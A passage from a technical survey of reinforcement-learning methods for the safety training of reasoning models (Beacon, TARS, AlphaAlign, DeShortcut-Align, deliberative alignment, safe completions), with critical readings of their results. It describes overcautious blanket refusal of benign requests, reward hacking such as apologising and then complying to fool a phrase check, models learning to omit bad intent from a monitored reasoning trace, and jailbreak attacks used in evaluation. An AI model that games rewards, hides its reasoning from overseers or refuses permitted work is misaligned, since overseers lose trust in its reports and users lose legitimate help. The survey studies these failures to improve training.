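$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat{A}_i^2 = \frac{G\sigma^2}{(\sigma+\delta)^2}$$

This is close to *G* unless the spread *σ* is nearly as small as *δ*. Eight harmful answers with scores between 0.10 and 0.12 therefore get advantages as large as those of eight answers with scores between 0 and 1. No advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65, so Hu and colleagues overstate the problem when they warn that a very small spread makes advantages explode, but small and possibly meaningless differences do get full weight. If every answer in a group is unsafe, the update would then reinforce the harmful answers that the reward model scored highest.

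### Unsafe diversification

Chen and colleagues describe a second failure on difficult harmful prompts, which they call unsafe diversification. The share of unsafe responses stayed high during training, while those responses became more varied in meaning.

Their explanation involves an entropy bonus, an extra term in the objective that rewards the policy for spreading its probability more evenly over possible responses. The purpose of such a bonus is to make the model keep trying alternatives. When all advantages are zero, the bonus and the KL penalty are the only terms left:

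$$J_{\mathrm{reg}}(\theta) = -\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \lambda_H \mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta)$$

In their second theorem, Chen and colleagues restrict attention to a set of responses that are all unsafe and maximise this expression. Setting its derivative to zero gives the best policy within that set:

$$\pi^*(y \mid q) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid q)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda_H}$$

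When both weights are positive, *α* is between 0 and 1, and raising probabilities to a power in that range brings them closer together. Chen and colleagues set both weights to 1.0, so *α* is 0.5. Two unsafe responses with reference probabilities of 80% and 20% would move to about 67% and 33%.

The mathematics is correct, but the result depends on the entropy bonus. Without it, *λ*ₕ is 0 and *α* is 1, so the best policy is the reference model and no flattening occurs. Chen and colleagues reasonably treat the bonus as a common addition in practice, but the GRPO objective in *DeepSeekMath* does not include one, so the theorem describes a single variant of GRPO.

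Without a bonus for diversity, training usually makes a model's responses less varied. *DAPO* reports that under plain PPO or GRPO, entropy fell quickly until the responses in some groups were nearly identical. It attributes this to the upper clip limit. At the usual setting of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the incentive to raise it further disappears, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit. Raising the upper limit to 0.28 kept the responses more diverse.

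Entropy bonuses are also hard to set:

- Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, found that a weight of 0.001 was stable. At 0.005, entropy had exploded by step 40, with probability spread almost evenly over the vocabulary and the output largely meaningless.
- *Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, reports that the same weight let entropy fall in a run on mathematics and made it rise excessively in a run on mathematics and code.
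- *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that no constant weight kept entropy in a healthy range, because the pressure towards collapse changed during training.
- *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) finds that long traces make the problem worse, since a bonus that is harmless over a short response can push a trace of thousands of tokens away from sensible reasoning.

Chen and colleagues' weight of 1.0 is 200 times the value that caused an explosion for Jiang, Li and colleagues. The figures are not directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues also used a strong KL penalty, which resists flattening. Still, a weight this large could have produced the diversification they observed. Running plain GRPO on the same prompts without the bonus would test this, but Chen and colleagues compared only variants of their own remedy.

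The theorem also does not show that unsafe behaviour persists, because it covers only unsafe responses. If a safe response is available, flattening can make it more likely. For example, if a prompt has one unsafe response at 98% and one safe response at 2%, an *α* of 0.5 would raise the safe response to 12.5% and the chance of a mixed group of eight from 15% to about 66%. Real models have vast numbers of possible responses, many of them gibberish, so this benefit may never appear. The evidence that unsafe behaviour persists comes from the experiment.

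### Beacon

Chen and colleagues' remedy, Beacon, adds four parts to GRPO. Two strengthen the training signal on harmful prompts, and two protect the model's behaviour on benign prompts.

To filter the eight rollouts, Beacon ranks them by advantage and pairs the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. It keeps the three pairs with the widest gaps and drops the fourth. In the earlier example with two safe rollouts, this would remove two of the six unsafe ones. Filtering focuses the update on rollouts with clearly different advantages, but it does not help when all eight have the same advantage.

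**Safe examples.** For every harmful prompt, Beacon also trains the model to reproduce a safe reference response, including its trace, final answer and end marker:

$$J_{\mathrm{safe}} = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid q)}{T}$$

where *y*\* is the reference response and *T* its length in tokens. This is supervised fine-tuning inside a reinforcement learning run. It gives the model a direction even when all eight of its own rollouts are unsafe. The references come from *ThinkSafe* (2026), by Lee, Park and colleagues, who had each model write them itself after an instruction to refuse, and then removed the ones that a guard model rated unsafe.

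**Separate rewards.** A reward model, ArmoRM, scores the trace and the answer for safety (*r*ₛ), utility (*r*ᵤ) and honesty (*r*ₒ). Beacon combines the scores differently for harmful and benign prompts:

$$R = F \times \begin{cases} r_s & \text{for a harmful prompt} \\ \min(r_s,\ \bar{r}) & \text{for a benign prompt} \end{cases}$$

Here *r̄* is the mean of the three scores, and *F* is 1 if the response has a valid format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model refuses a benign request and scores 0.9 for safety, 0.2 for utility and 0.7 for honesty. Its reward is the mean, 0.6, so an equally safe and honest response that is more useful gets a higher reward.

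Beacon adds a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, but only on benign prompts. Chen and colleagues say this avoids restricting the changes that harmful prompts require. However, their basic GRPO objective already applies a KL penalty with a weight of 1.0 to all prompts, so it still restricts those changes, and the extra penalty adds a tighter restriction on benign prompts.

Chen and colleagues report an average safety error, which is the mean of four rates: harmful responses on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and refusals on XSTest's safe prompts. Llama-Guard-3 judged harmfulness. The results for Qwen3-8B were as follows:

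| Model | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | XSTest refusals | Average safety error | Average reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.05% | 4.47% | 38.35% | 0.40% | 19.57% | 76.08% |
| Plain GRPO | 27.74% | 2.24% | 30.10% | 2.00% | 15.52% | 78.07% |
| Beacon | 3.99% | 0.32% | 2.00% | 1.20% | 1.88% | 80.64% |

Over-refusal makes up only a quarter of the average, so a model that refused everything would score 25%, not far above the original model's 19.57%. Beacon's result does not depend on this weighting, because all three harmfulness rates fell sharply while over-refusal stayed low. It does not seem to depend on the judge either, since the average was 2.10% with GPT-6 as the judge and 1.94% with human annotators.

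Results on the R1 models were less even. After plain GRPO, the 8B model refused 25.6% of XSTest's safe prompts. Beacon reduced that to 0.4% and lowered the average safety error from 16.12% to 6.27%. The 7B model gave harmful responses to 30.9% of HarmBench prompts after Beacon, only slightly less than the 31.9% after plain GRPO.

### Which part of Beacon did the work

Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with some of the parts removed:

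| Parts included | Safety error | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 15.52% | 2.00% |
| Filtering only | 5.16% | 10.20% |
| Filtering and safe examples | 2.36% | 14.40% |
| All except filtering | 5.42% | 1.40% |
| All except safe examples | 4.68% | 1.60% |
| All except separate rewards | 2.04% | 7.80% |
| All except the benign KL penalty | 2.25% | 6.60% |
| All four | 1.88% | 1.20% |

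The separate rewards and the benign KL penalty reduce over-refusal. Without either of them, the model refused 10% to 14% of the safe prompts, and with both it refused less than 2%.

It is harder to say what made the model safer. In Chen and colleagues' theory, the safe examples should matter most, because only they supply a direction when every rollout is unsafe. Yet the version without them achieved most of the improvement over plain GRPO, with an error of 4.68%. Filtering alone lowered the error to 5.16%, a surprisingly large effect for a step that discards a quarter of the rollouts and cannot help with uniform groups. The model also refused five times as many safe prompts as after plain GRPO, so part of this gain came from general caution.

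The ablation table gives one version of Beacon a 14.40% refusal rate on XSTest and a safety error of 2.36%. These figures cannot both be right if safety error is the usual four-test average, because the XSTest rate alone would bring that average to at least 3.60%. Leaving XSTest out does not resolve the conflict, because the full version of Beacon would then score 2.10%, not the reported 1.88%. Differences of a few tenths of a point between versions are therefore weak evidence.

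Chen and colleagues credit the safe examples with raising the share of safe rollouts during training from 24.34% to 49.74%. But a version that kept the other three parts and left out the safe examples reached 50.38%, so the examples are not the only way to get that increase.

Lee and colleagues reduced Qwen3-8B's error to 4.50% by fine-tuning it on self-written examples, without reinforcement learning. Beacon reached 4.68% without its safe examples and 1.88% with them. On these figures, supervised examples and Beacon's modified reinforcement learning are about equally effective alone and work better together. Beacon's headline result therefore does not show what rewards can do alone. How the two are combined also seems to matter, since fine-tuning followed by ordinary GRPO left an error of 12.49%, worse than Lee and colleagues' fine-tuning alone. Chen and colleagues do not explain why.

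### Beacon against adversarial prompts

Chen and colleagues tested Beacon on 300 HarmBench behaviours using the automated attacks GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and TAP. GCG searches for text that changes the model's output, PAIR and TAP reword the request, and AutoDAN uses templates. The average attack success rate was 1.33% for Beacon, 6.58% for ThinkSafe and 11.75% for plain GRPO.

These rates are lower than the same models' rates of harmful responses on HarmBench in the main safety test (3.99%, 9.14% and 27.74%), whereas an effective attack should raise the rate. The two tests may have used different prompts or judges, but the attacks look weak compared with Zhang and colleagues' rewriting program, which got Qwen3-14B to comply with nearly every harmful question.

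It is also unclear how far the attacks were adapted to Beacon. Chen and colleagues follow the procedure of Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026). *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* identifies two of its attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, as running directly on the defended model with access to its parameters. Of these two, Beacon was tested only against GCG. If the prompts for the other three attacks were written against a different model, a low success rate might mean only that they did not transfer to Beacon. None of the four attacks changes how long the model thinks or supplies the opening of its trace, so the results do not show how Beacon behaves under forced thinking.

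## Rewards based on the final answer

GRPO works with any reward, so what the model learns depends on what the reward measures. Safety training most often scores only the final answer, for safety when the prompt is harmful and for helpfulness when it is benign. Beacon is an exception because it also gives its reward model the reasoning trace. Some other methods give the judge a written policy to apply.

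Scoring only the answer is simple and can make a small model much harder to trick. However, a model can get a high safety reward by refusing everything, and much of the design of these methods is meant to prevent that.

### The TARS recipe

TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), a recipe from Kim and colleagues, turns Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model that does not write reasoning traces, into a reasoning model in two stages.

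The first stage is a light round of supervised fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues took 1,000 harmful prompts from existing datasets, collected four traces and answers for each from DeepSeek-R1, and removed the examples with empty traces, which left about 3,600. They trained on these for only three passes at a low learning rate, so that the model learned the format of a trace and some ways of thinking about harm without settling on one kind of response. The examples did not all have to be safe. After this stage, the model's traces were long and repetitive, but its responses to the same prompt varied. GRPO needs that variety because it learns only from differences between rollouts.

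The second stage applies GRPO to 2,000 prompts of three types:

- Harmful prompts come from two public datasets and from an attacking program that targeted the lightly trained model. The program combined ten kinds of risk with twelve styles, such as slang and role play.
- Harmless prompts are ordinary requests from a dataset called UltraFeedback.
- Ambiguous prompts come from OR-Bench, whose makers had language models rewrite harmful requests into benign ones that still look dangerous.

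Harmless and ambiguous prompts are both benign, and TARS uses equal numbers of them. The reward for a rollout is

$$R = F \times \begin{cases} s & \text{for a harmful prompt} \\ \dfrac{1}{1+e^{-h}} & \text{for a benign prompt} \end{cases} \qquad s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m < 0.1 \\ 1 - m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *m* is the answer's highest harm score from OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that rates text from 0 to 1 in categories such as hate and violence. The helpfulness score *h* comes from GRM, an open reward model that takes the prompt and the answer as input. The formula converts *h* to a number between 0 and 1. *F* is 1 if the markers around the trace are present and in the right order, and 0 otherwise.

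| Prompt | Format | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Valid | Top harm score of 0.05 | 1 |
| Harmful | Valid | Top harm score of 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Benign | Valid | Helpfulness score of 1.2 | About 0.77 |
| Either | Broken | Any | 0 |

Because of the 0.1 threshold, a flat refusal and a thoughtful redirection earn the same reward if both have low harm scores. Kim and colleagues chose this threshold to leave the model room to explore.

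Above the threshold, the reward falls gradually as the harm score rises, so among harmful rollouts the update favours the mildest.

### Why harmful prompts alone teach blanket refusal

Kim and colleagues first trained the model on harmful prompts alone with the safety reward. The reward quickly approached its maximum, responses became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests. For a test prompt about how to shoot a goal in football, the trace mentioned the possibility of injuring another player, and the answer gave no instructions. In a more extreme case, the supervised examples had included empty traces, and the model refused without reasoning first.

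The reward explains this behaviour. A refusal earns the full reward on every harmful prompt, so the model can earn it without working out what the user wants. An irrelevant or blank answer would earn the same. Since a refusal needs little reasoning, nothing keeps the trace long, and the model drifted towards the shortest traces from the first stage. Once nearly every rollout earns 1, the advantages are close to zero and training does little to correct the behaviour. If the training set contains no benign prompts, the model is also never penalised for refusing one. This is a case of reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward without doing what the designers wanted.

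Adding benign prompts discourages blanket refusal, because refusing an ordinary request gets a low helpfulness score. The model then has to distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones to do well on both. Kim and colleagues also tried scoring the answers to harmful prompts with GRM instead of the safety classifier. This gave a similar trade-off between safety and refusals, but across a narrower range. They preferred separate rewards because these let a developer make the model safer by accepting more refusals.

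The proportion of harmful prompts controls that choice. Kim and colleagues trained models on five mixtures, in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the prompts were harmful. As the proportion rose, the models became safer, refused more benign prompts and wrote shorter traces.

In a further experiment, including the ambiguous prompts reduced refusals without making the models less safe. In another, a heavier first stage, with a higher learning rate and twice as many passes, led to a worse and narrower range of trade-offs after reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the loss of variety in the model's responses.

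### TARS under attack

The main test used 400 HarmBench behaviours and four attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and PAP, which rewords requests using persuasion techniques. All except PAP adapted to the model under test. Kim and colleagues measured over-refusal on XSTest's safe prompts.

The researchers compared TARS with three other ways of training the same lightly trained model on the same prompts: supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's responses, preference optimization on pairs ranked by the TARS reward, and reinforcement learning without reasoning traces, for which they also removed the traces from the first stage. TARS gave the best balance of safety and helpfulness. Reinforcement learning without traces did better than supervised fine-tuning with them, so the rewards seem to have mattered more here than the traces.

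For the models trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, Kim and colleagues also report how often each response contained the marker that closes the trace:

| Attack | Training | Responses with a closing marker | Attack success rate in those responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | TARS | 68.7% | 7.2% |
| GCG | Supervised fine-tuning | 91.9% | 17.3% |
| PAIR | TARS | 99.9% | 5.6% |
| PAIR | Supervised fine-tuning | 94.8% | 27.0% |

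The supervised version might have done better with a lower learning rate. Every supervised version used a rate at least three times that of the light first stage, and Kim and colleagues had found that heavier fine-tuning reduces variety. They tried longer training and more carefully selected examples, but neither closed the gap.

GCG broke the format of almost a third of TARS's responses. When the marker was missing, the attack success rate was 16.2% for TARS and 21.1% for the supervised version. In some responses that had the marker, TARS wrote a harmful answer where its reasoning should have been, followed by a safe answer. The test counts these as successful defences.

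The 1.5B TARS models also balanced safety and refusals better than Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and better than 7B and 8B models trained with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal representations behind harmful output. Their lead over the 8B circuit-breaker model was small on XSTest. The 7B circuit-breaker model did poorly partly because it answered many safe prompts with gibberish.

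Kim and colleagues argue that TARS works by teaching the model to reason more about difficult requests. On SORRY-Bench, the model's reasoning traces averaged 290 tokens for hate speech and 457 for advice that requires a qualified professional. The difference in answer length was even larger, 165 tokens compared with 609, so the traces may have been longer just because there was more to say.

Another of their results suggests some of the benefit arises before the reasoning starts. They compared the models' internal representations of GCG attack prompts and XSTest's safe prompts before the reasoning trace, and found the clearest separation in TARS. This fits Ri and colleagues' finding that a model's decision is often predictable before it has written any reasoning. However, the separation is weak evidence that the representations reflect harmfulness, because GCG adds odd strings of text that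 could set its prompts apart from ordinary questions.

### Checking for refusals in AlphaAlign

*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies an even simpler reward to chat models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The safety reward needs only a label for each training prompt, harmful or benign. The method has no supervised stage and trains the model by reinforcement learning with PPO, using a prompt template that instructs it to assess the safety of the request before answering. Training needed fewer than 200 steps.

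The reward checks for refusals and scores helpfulness separately:

$$R = aF + \begin{cases} bV & \text{for a harmful prompt} \\ -bV + H & \text{for a benign prompt} \end{cases}$$

*F* is 1 for a valid format, *V* is 1 for a refusal, and *a* and *b* are weights. *H* is a bonus for helpful answers. A reward model scores the answers in a group, and each answer that is not a refusal gets a bonus equal to the number of standard deviations its score is above the group's average. Answers below the average get no bonus and no penalty. Zhang and colleagues left out the penalty so that mediocre answers to benign prompts would not interfere with the safety signal.

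If both weights are 1, for example, a correctly formatted response to a harmful prompt earns 2 if it refuses and 1 if it complies. On a benign prompt, a refusal earns 0, a below-average answer earns 1, and an answer 1.5 standard deviations above the average earns 2.5.

AlphaAlign detects refusals by searching for about 20 stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". This takes little compute, but the model could exploit it. A harmful answer that begins with an apology would earn the full safety reward, while a safe redirection without any of the phrases would earn only the format reward. Souly and colleagues found that phrase-matching was the least accurate way to judge responses. Such errors could do more damage in a training reward, because training reinforces whatever scores highly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explored more sophisticated checks.

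These are the attack success rates and over-refusal rates before and after training:

| Model | PAIR | GCG | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 67.7% → 4.6% | 49.0% → 0.8% | 11.1% → 8.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 10.8% → 0.6% | 13.2% → 0.8% | 11.1% → 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.4% → 0.2% | 11.0% → 0.0% | 3.7% → 6.9% |

The over-refusal figures come from benign prompts in a test called CoCoNot, because AlphaAlign's training data included XSTest. The over-refusal rate nearly doubled in the 7B model, although Zhang and colleagues present the method as reducing it. Supervised training on plain refusals also brought that model's PAIR rate down to 0.2%, with an over-refusal rate of 12.7%. At this size, AlphaAlign's main advantage over plain refusal training was that it refused fewer benign prompts. In mathematics, the Qwen models gained 4.4 and 2.9 percentage points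 and Llama lost 8.3 on a set of school problems.

The attack tests applied the phrase check first and then Llama Guard, so they partly reused the training reward. If a model had learned to apologise and then comply, the phrase check could have missed it.

AlphaAlign does not reward the reasoning, but Zhang and colleagues expect it to improve anyway because good reasoning should lead to better answers. As evidence, they show that words such as "illegal" became more likely early in the response to an attack. But the template requires the model to begin with a safety assessment, which would make such words common whether or not they influenced the decision.

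### Surface cues and DeShortcut-Align

A model can earn nearly the maximum safety reward without learning to recognise harmful intent. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether refusals depended on two surface cues: sensitive vocabulary and the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins.

To test the effect of vocabulary, they took 150 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and had GPT-4o write 150 benign ones that used the same sensitive words. A 7B R1 model trained with plain GRPO complied with 1.3% of the harmful prompts but also refused 94.7% of the benign ones. Testing on the harmful prompts alone would have made the training look almost completely successful.

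Liu and colleagues describe no benign prompts for this stage except those their own method creates, so plain GRPO training appears to have used only harmful prompts. If so, the test shows the same blanket refusal that Kim and colleagues saw, measured with better-matched prompts.

Liu and colleagues also tracked how these habits developed:

- In the first 40 steps, the reward rose quickly and the model's safety came to depend more on the template.
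- From step 40 to step 100, this dependence weakened, but over-refusal kept rising.
- After step 100, the reward was close to 1 and the training signal had almost disappeared.

DeShortcut-Align uses an answer-based reward similar to TARS's. GPT-4o scores answers to harmful prompts for safety and answers to benign prompts for helpfulness, and a response with a broken format or garbled text gets a reward of 0. The method also adds one measure against each cue.

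For vocabulary, it first identifies the words that trigger refusals. It replaces one token of a harmful prompt at a time with a neutral mask and measures how much the probability of the refusal changes:

$$\mathrm{TSS}(x_i) = \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde{X}^{(i)}, z, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid X, z, y_{<t})\Big)\right|$$

*X* is the original prompt, *X̃*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the prompt with token *x*ᵢ masked, *z* is the trace, and *y* is a refusal of *n* tokens. Liu and colleagues average this score over three versions of the template and select up to 15 of the highest-scoring tokens. GPT-4o then writes a benign request containing those tokens. They add this request to the training prompts, so a model that refuses whenever it encounters those words loses reward.

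For the template, the method takes each rollout with a safety score above 0.8, hides the template from the model and trains it to produce the same rollout again. The loss is

$$L = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid X_{\text{hidden}})$$

where *y* is here the whole rollout. This is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own safe responses, so DeShortcut-Align, like Beacon, does not rely on rewards alone.

Liu and colleagues report these results for the 7B R1 model, including a version trained with TARS:

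| Training | Attack success rate | Attack success rate without template | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 54.8% | 1.7% |
| Plain PPO | 1.8% | 19.2% | 79.3% |
| Plain GRPO | 0.1% | 6.6% | 74.3% |
| TARS | 21.0% | 36.2% | 12.3% |
| DeShortcut-Align | 2.9% | 6.6% | 31.0% |

Each attack success rate is averaged across three collections of harmful prompts, and the over-refusal rate across three sets of 100 benign prompts. Over-refusal here includes any response that does not fully comply, such as one with an unnecessary warning.

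The large drop in over-refusal is the clearest benefit. Without the template, the models trained with DeShortcut-Align and plain GRPO both complied with 6.6% of harmful prompts. Liu and colleagues report that DeShortcut-Align reduced the gap between the attack success rates with and without the template by 44% compared with plain GRPO, but the gap shrank only because DeShortcut-Align was slightly less safe with the template. The method did help two other models when the template was missing, lowering the attack success rate from 12.1% to 8.7% for the 14B R1 model and from 13.9% to 7.1% for Qwen3-4B.

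Removing one measure at a time shows that each mainly affects its own cue. Without the new benign prompts, over-refusal on the 7B model was 70.0%. With those prompts but without the template training, over-refusal was 28.7%, though the attack success rate rose by 12.9 percentage points when the template was missing.

Adding benign prompts reduces over-refusal more than carefully choosing the words in them. In a supervised version of the method, benign prompts built around randomly chosen words reduced over-refusal from 48.7% to 35.3%, and those built around the highest-scoring words reduced it to 28.0%. The highest-scoring words also helped preserve safety, with an attack success rate of 14.1% against 19.8% for random words.

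DeShortcut-Align complied with far fewer harmful prompts than TARS but refused far more benign ones, so the table does not show that either is better overall. Liu and colleagues report only one version of TARS, and training it on a larger proportion of harmful prompts would probably have made it more cautious. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against TARS 30% of the time, which supports the criticism in *RAPO* that methods of this kind do not address how well safety carries over to more complex jailbreaks.

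### What the reward does not measure

A reward based only on the final answer gives a refusal the same score whether the reasoning trace before it is harmless or full of dangerous instructions, so GRPO can reinforce a dangerous trace along with the refusal. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that PPO and GRPO made final outputs safe but failed to align the reasoning. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* warns that rewarding safe answers may leave such mismatches between reasoning and answer in place.

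The reward also does not depend on why the model refused. A model that refuses a harmful prompt because it recognises a plan to hurt someone gets the same reward as one that refuses because the prompt contains the word "kill". Their rewards differ only if the training set includes benign prompts with that word, so the choice of prompts matters as much as the reward formula.

TARS's safety classifier can also miss harm that depends on the question, because it scores the answer without it.

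A good answer also doesn't show that the reasoning contributed to it. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026), who had both worked on TARS, argue that reasoning often acts as a "rubber stamp" for a response the model was already going to give. They trained a 1.5B model with a separate reward for the reasoning trace and compared it with answer-only training. Their score was the quadratic mean of the share of attacks resisted and the share of benign prompts answered. The new model scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for answer-only training and 0.909 for a 7B version of TARS. A model that refused everything would still score 0.71 on this measure, so the differences are modest.

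Training that targets the reasoning may not solve this problem either. Ri and colleagues examined several defences, including two that use preferences or rewards to improve safety reasoning, and found that none made the traces more deliberative.

During training, the model continues only from reasoning it wrote itself, so it is never directly rewarded for responding safely to an opening written by something else. Kim and Kumar tested this case by replacing the start of the trace with harmful reasoning from another model. On two sets of harmful prompts, their answer-only model scored 0.869 and 0.769 for answer safety, compared with 0.610 and 0.677 for Qwen3-1.7B. The comparison is imperfect because the two models had different starting points and the Moderation API supplied both the training reward and the test scores. Still, answer-only training seems to give some protection against openings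 it never included. One possible reason is that some of the model's own traces turned harmful during training, and it earned the full reward only when it still gave a safe answer.

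## Rewards based on a written safety policy

TARS takes its safety reward from a classifier with fixed categories of harm, so a developer who wants different rules needs a different classifier. A more flexible approach is to write the rules down and have a language model judge each response against them. Developers call these written rules a safety policy or specification. In reinforcement learning, "policy" has a separate meaning, which is the model being trained.

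OpenAI has published two methods of this kind, deliberative alignment in 2024 and safe-completion training in 2025, and has used both in commercial models. Most of the evidence for them comes from OpenAI's own tests. Researchers working with open models have found that teaching a model explicit rules can make it refuse too much.

### Deliberative alignment

Constitutional AI had already used written principles, but only to label training data. The model never saw the principles and had to infer them from the labels. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules directly, in four steps:

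1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. The model receives prompts that raise safety questions, each with the part of the policy that covers that kind of request. It writes traces that refer to the rules, followed by answers. A judge model with access to the policy filters out poor examples.
3. OpenAI removes the policy text from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining prompts, traces and answers.
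4. The model then trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward from the same judge.

After step 3, each example pairs a prompt that omits the policy with a trace that discusses the rules in detail. To reproduce such a trace, the model has to learn the rules and when they apply, and it can then recall them without a reminder in the prompt. People write the policy but none of the training traces or answers.

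OpenAI illustrates the result with an example in which a user encoded a request for help hiding payments from the police. In its reasoning trace, o1 decoded the request, identified the encoding as an attempt to trick it and recalled the rule against helping with wrongdoing, and it then refused.

### Why the judge does not read the trace

The judge sees the traces when it filters examples in step 2, but not during reinforcement learning. *Deliberative alignment*, an explainer from the AI safety education organisation BlueDot Impact, says this is because a model that loses reward for writing down a bad intention can learn to leave it out of the trace and still act on it. In October 2026, Google described something similar happening in one of its training runs.

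Scott Alexander makes the same point in *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* (Astral Codex Ten) with a story from school. His history teacher graded students on written reflections about how they had done their homework, so they all described diligent research, although they had used Wikipedia.

This reward cannot penalise a dangerous reasoning trace, so deliberative alignment relies on the supervised stage to shape the reasoning and the reward to shape the answer.

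### Results from 2024

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted more of the StrongREJECT jailbreaks than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro (all long since replaced), and refused fewer of XSTest's safe prompts. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the safety training, because the four models differed in many other ways.

The jailbreaks may also have been too easy to resist. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that they were designed for models without this training, and expects new attacks on o1's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues' rewriting program did get past early o1 models within a few attempts.

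In the full paper, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) use ablations to separate the two training stages. They conclude that the supervised examples give the model a strong starting point for safety reasoning, which reinforcement learning then refines.

An experiment on open models supports the first part of that conclusion. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with reinforcement learning alone. These models were more than 10 percentage points less safe than models that had a supervised stage first, possibly because they produced too few safe rollouts to learn from.

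### Safe-completion training

A model that learns when to refuse has to infer what the user intends. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that small changes in wording can change the model's response. The researchers asked OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnic material in two ways. It gave full instructions when the request read like an engineering problem but refused outright when the wording was slightly more suspicious, even though the information would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

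Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the response instead of the user's intent. It keeps the stages of deliberative alignment but changes the behaviour they teach. In the supervised examples, the model chooses between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out operational details, and a refusal with reasons and safer alternatives. The reward in the reinforcement learning stage is

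$$r = h \cdot s$$

where *s* measures how well the response follows the safety policy and *h* how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation gets an *s* of 0, and a minor one falls somewhere in between. A response can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives. As in deliberative alignment, the judges see only the prompt and the final response.

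These invented scores for one dangerous request show how the formula works:

| Response | *s* | *h* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Full answer with a minor violation | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

TARS would give the flat refusal full reward, but this formula gives it almost none. The formula is the same for every prompt, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything, even if the training set contains few benign prompts.

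As the last row shows, multiplication lets extra helpfulness make up for a minor violation. This is a weakness because Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy. How strict the training is therefore depends on how steeply the judge lowers *s* for violations.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. Under the old version, the model was supposed to refuse if a prompt asked for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, it should refuse if its response would make a harmful act materially easier, so it may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not detailed instructions. Stated intent still matters. If someone announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

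Other researchers want to improve refusals without changing which prompts the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model towards explanations and constructive alternatives while it writes its response.

### Safe completions compared with refusals

Yuan and colleagues trained and compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking. This second comparison is more realistic but less controlled, because GPT-5 Thinking was also a newer and more capable model.

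The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. A reasoning model classified each prompt as benign, malicious or dual-use (could serve good or bad ends). In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on the other two groups about the same. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe responses more often than o3 in all three groups, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

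Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale in the controlled comparison. The scale gives 1 point to a flat refusal, 2 to a response with safety education and 3 to one with helpful alternatives. Training had also rewarded safety education and helpful alternatives, so some of the gain came from grading the model on what it had been trained to do. The graders scored helpfulness only for safe responses, so the two averages cover different sets of responses.

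Human ratings are better evidence, because the raters did not see OpenAI's policy. Three to five people compared each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity:

| Comparison | Model | Responses rated safe | Rated more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| Commercial | o3 | 85% | 32% |
| Commercial | GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

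The helpfulness figures exclude ties. In the controlled comparison, safety improved only slightly, so the main benefit was greater helpfulness at about the same level of risk.
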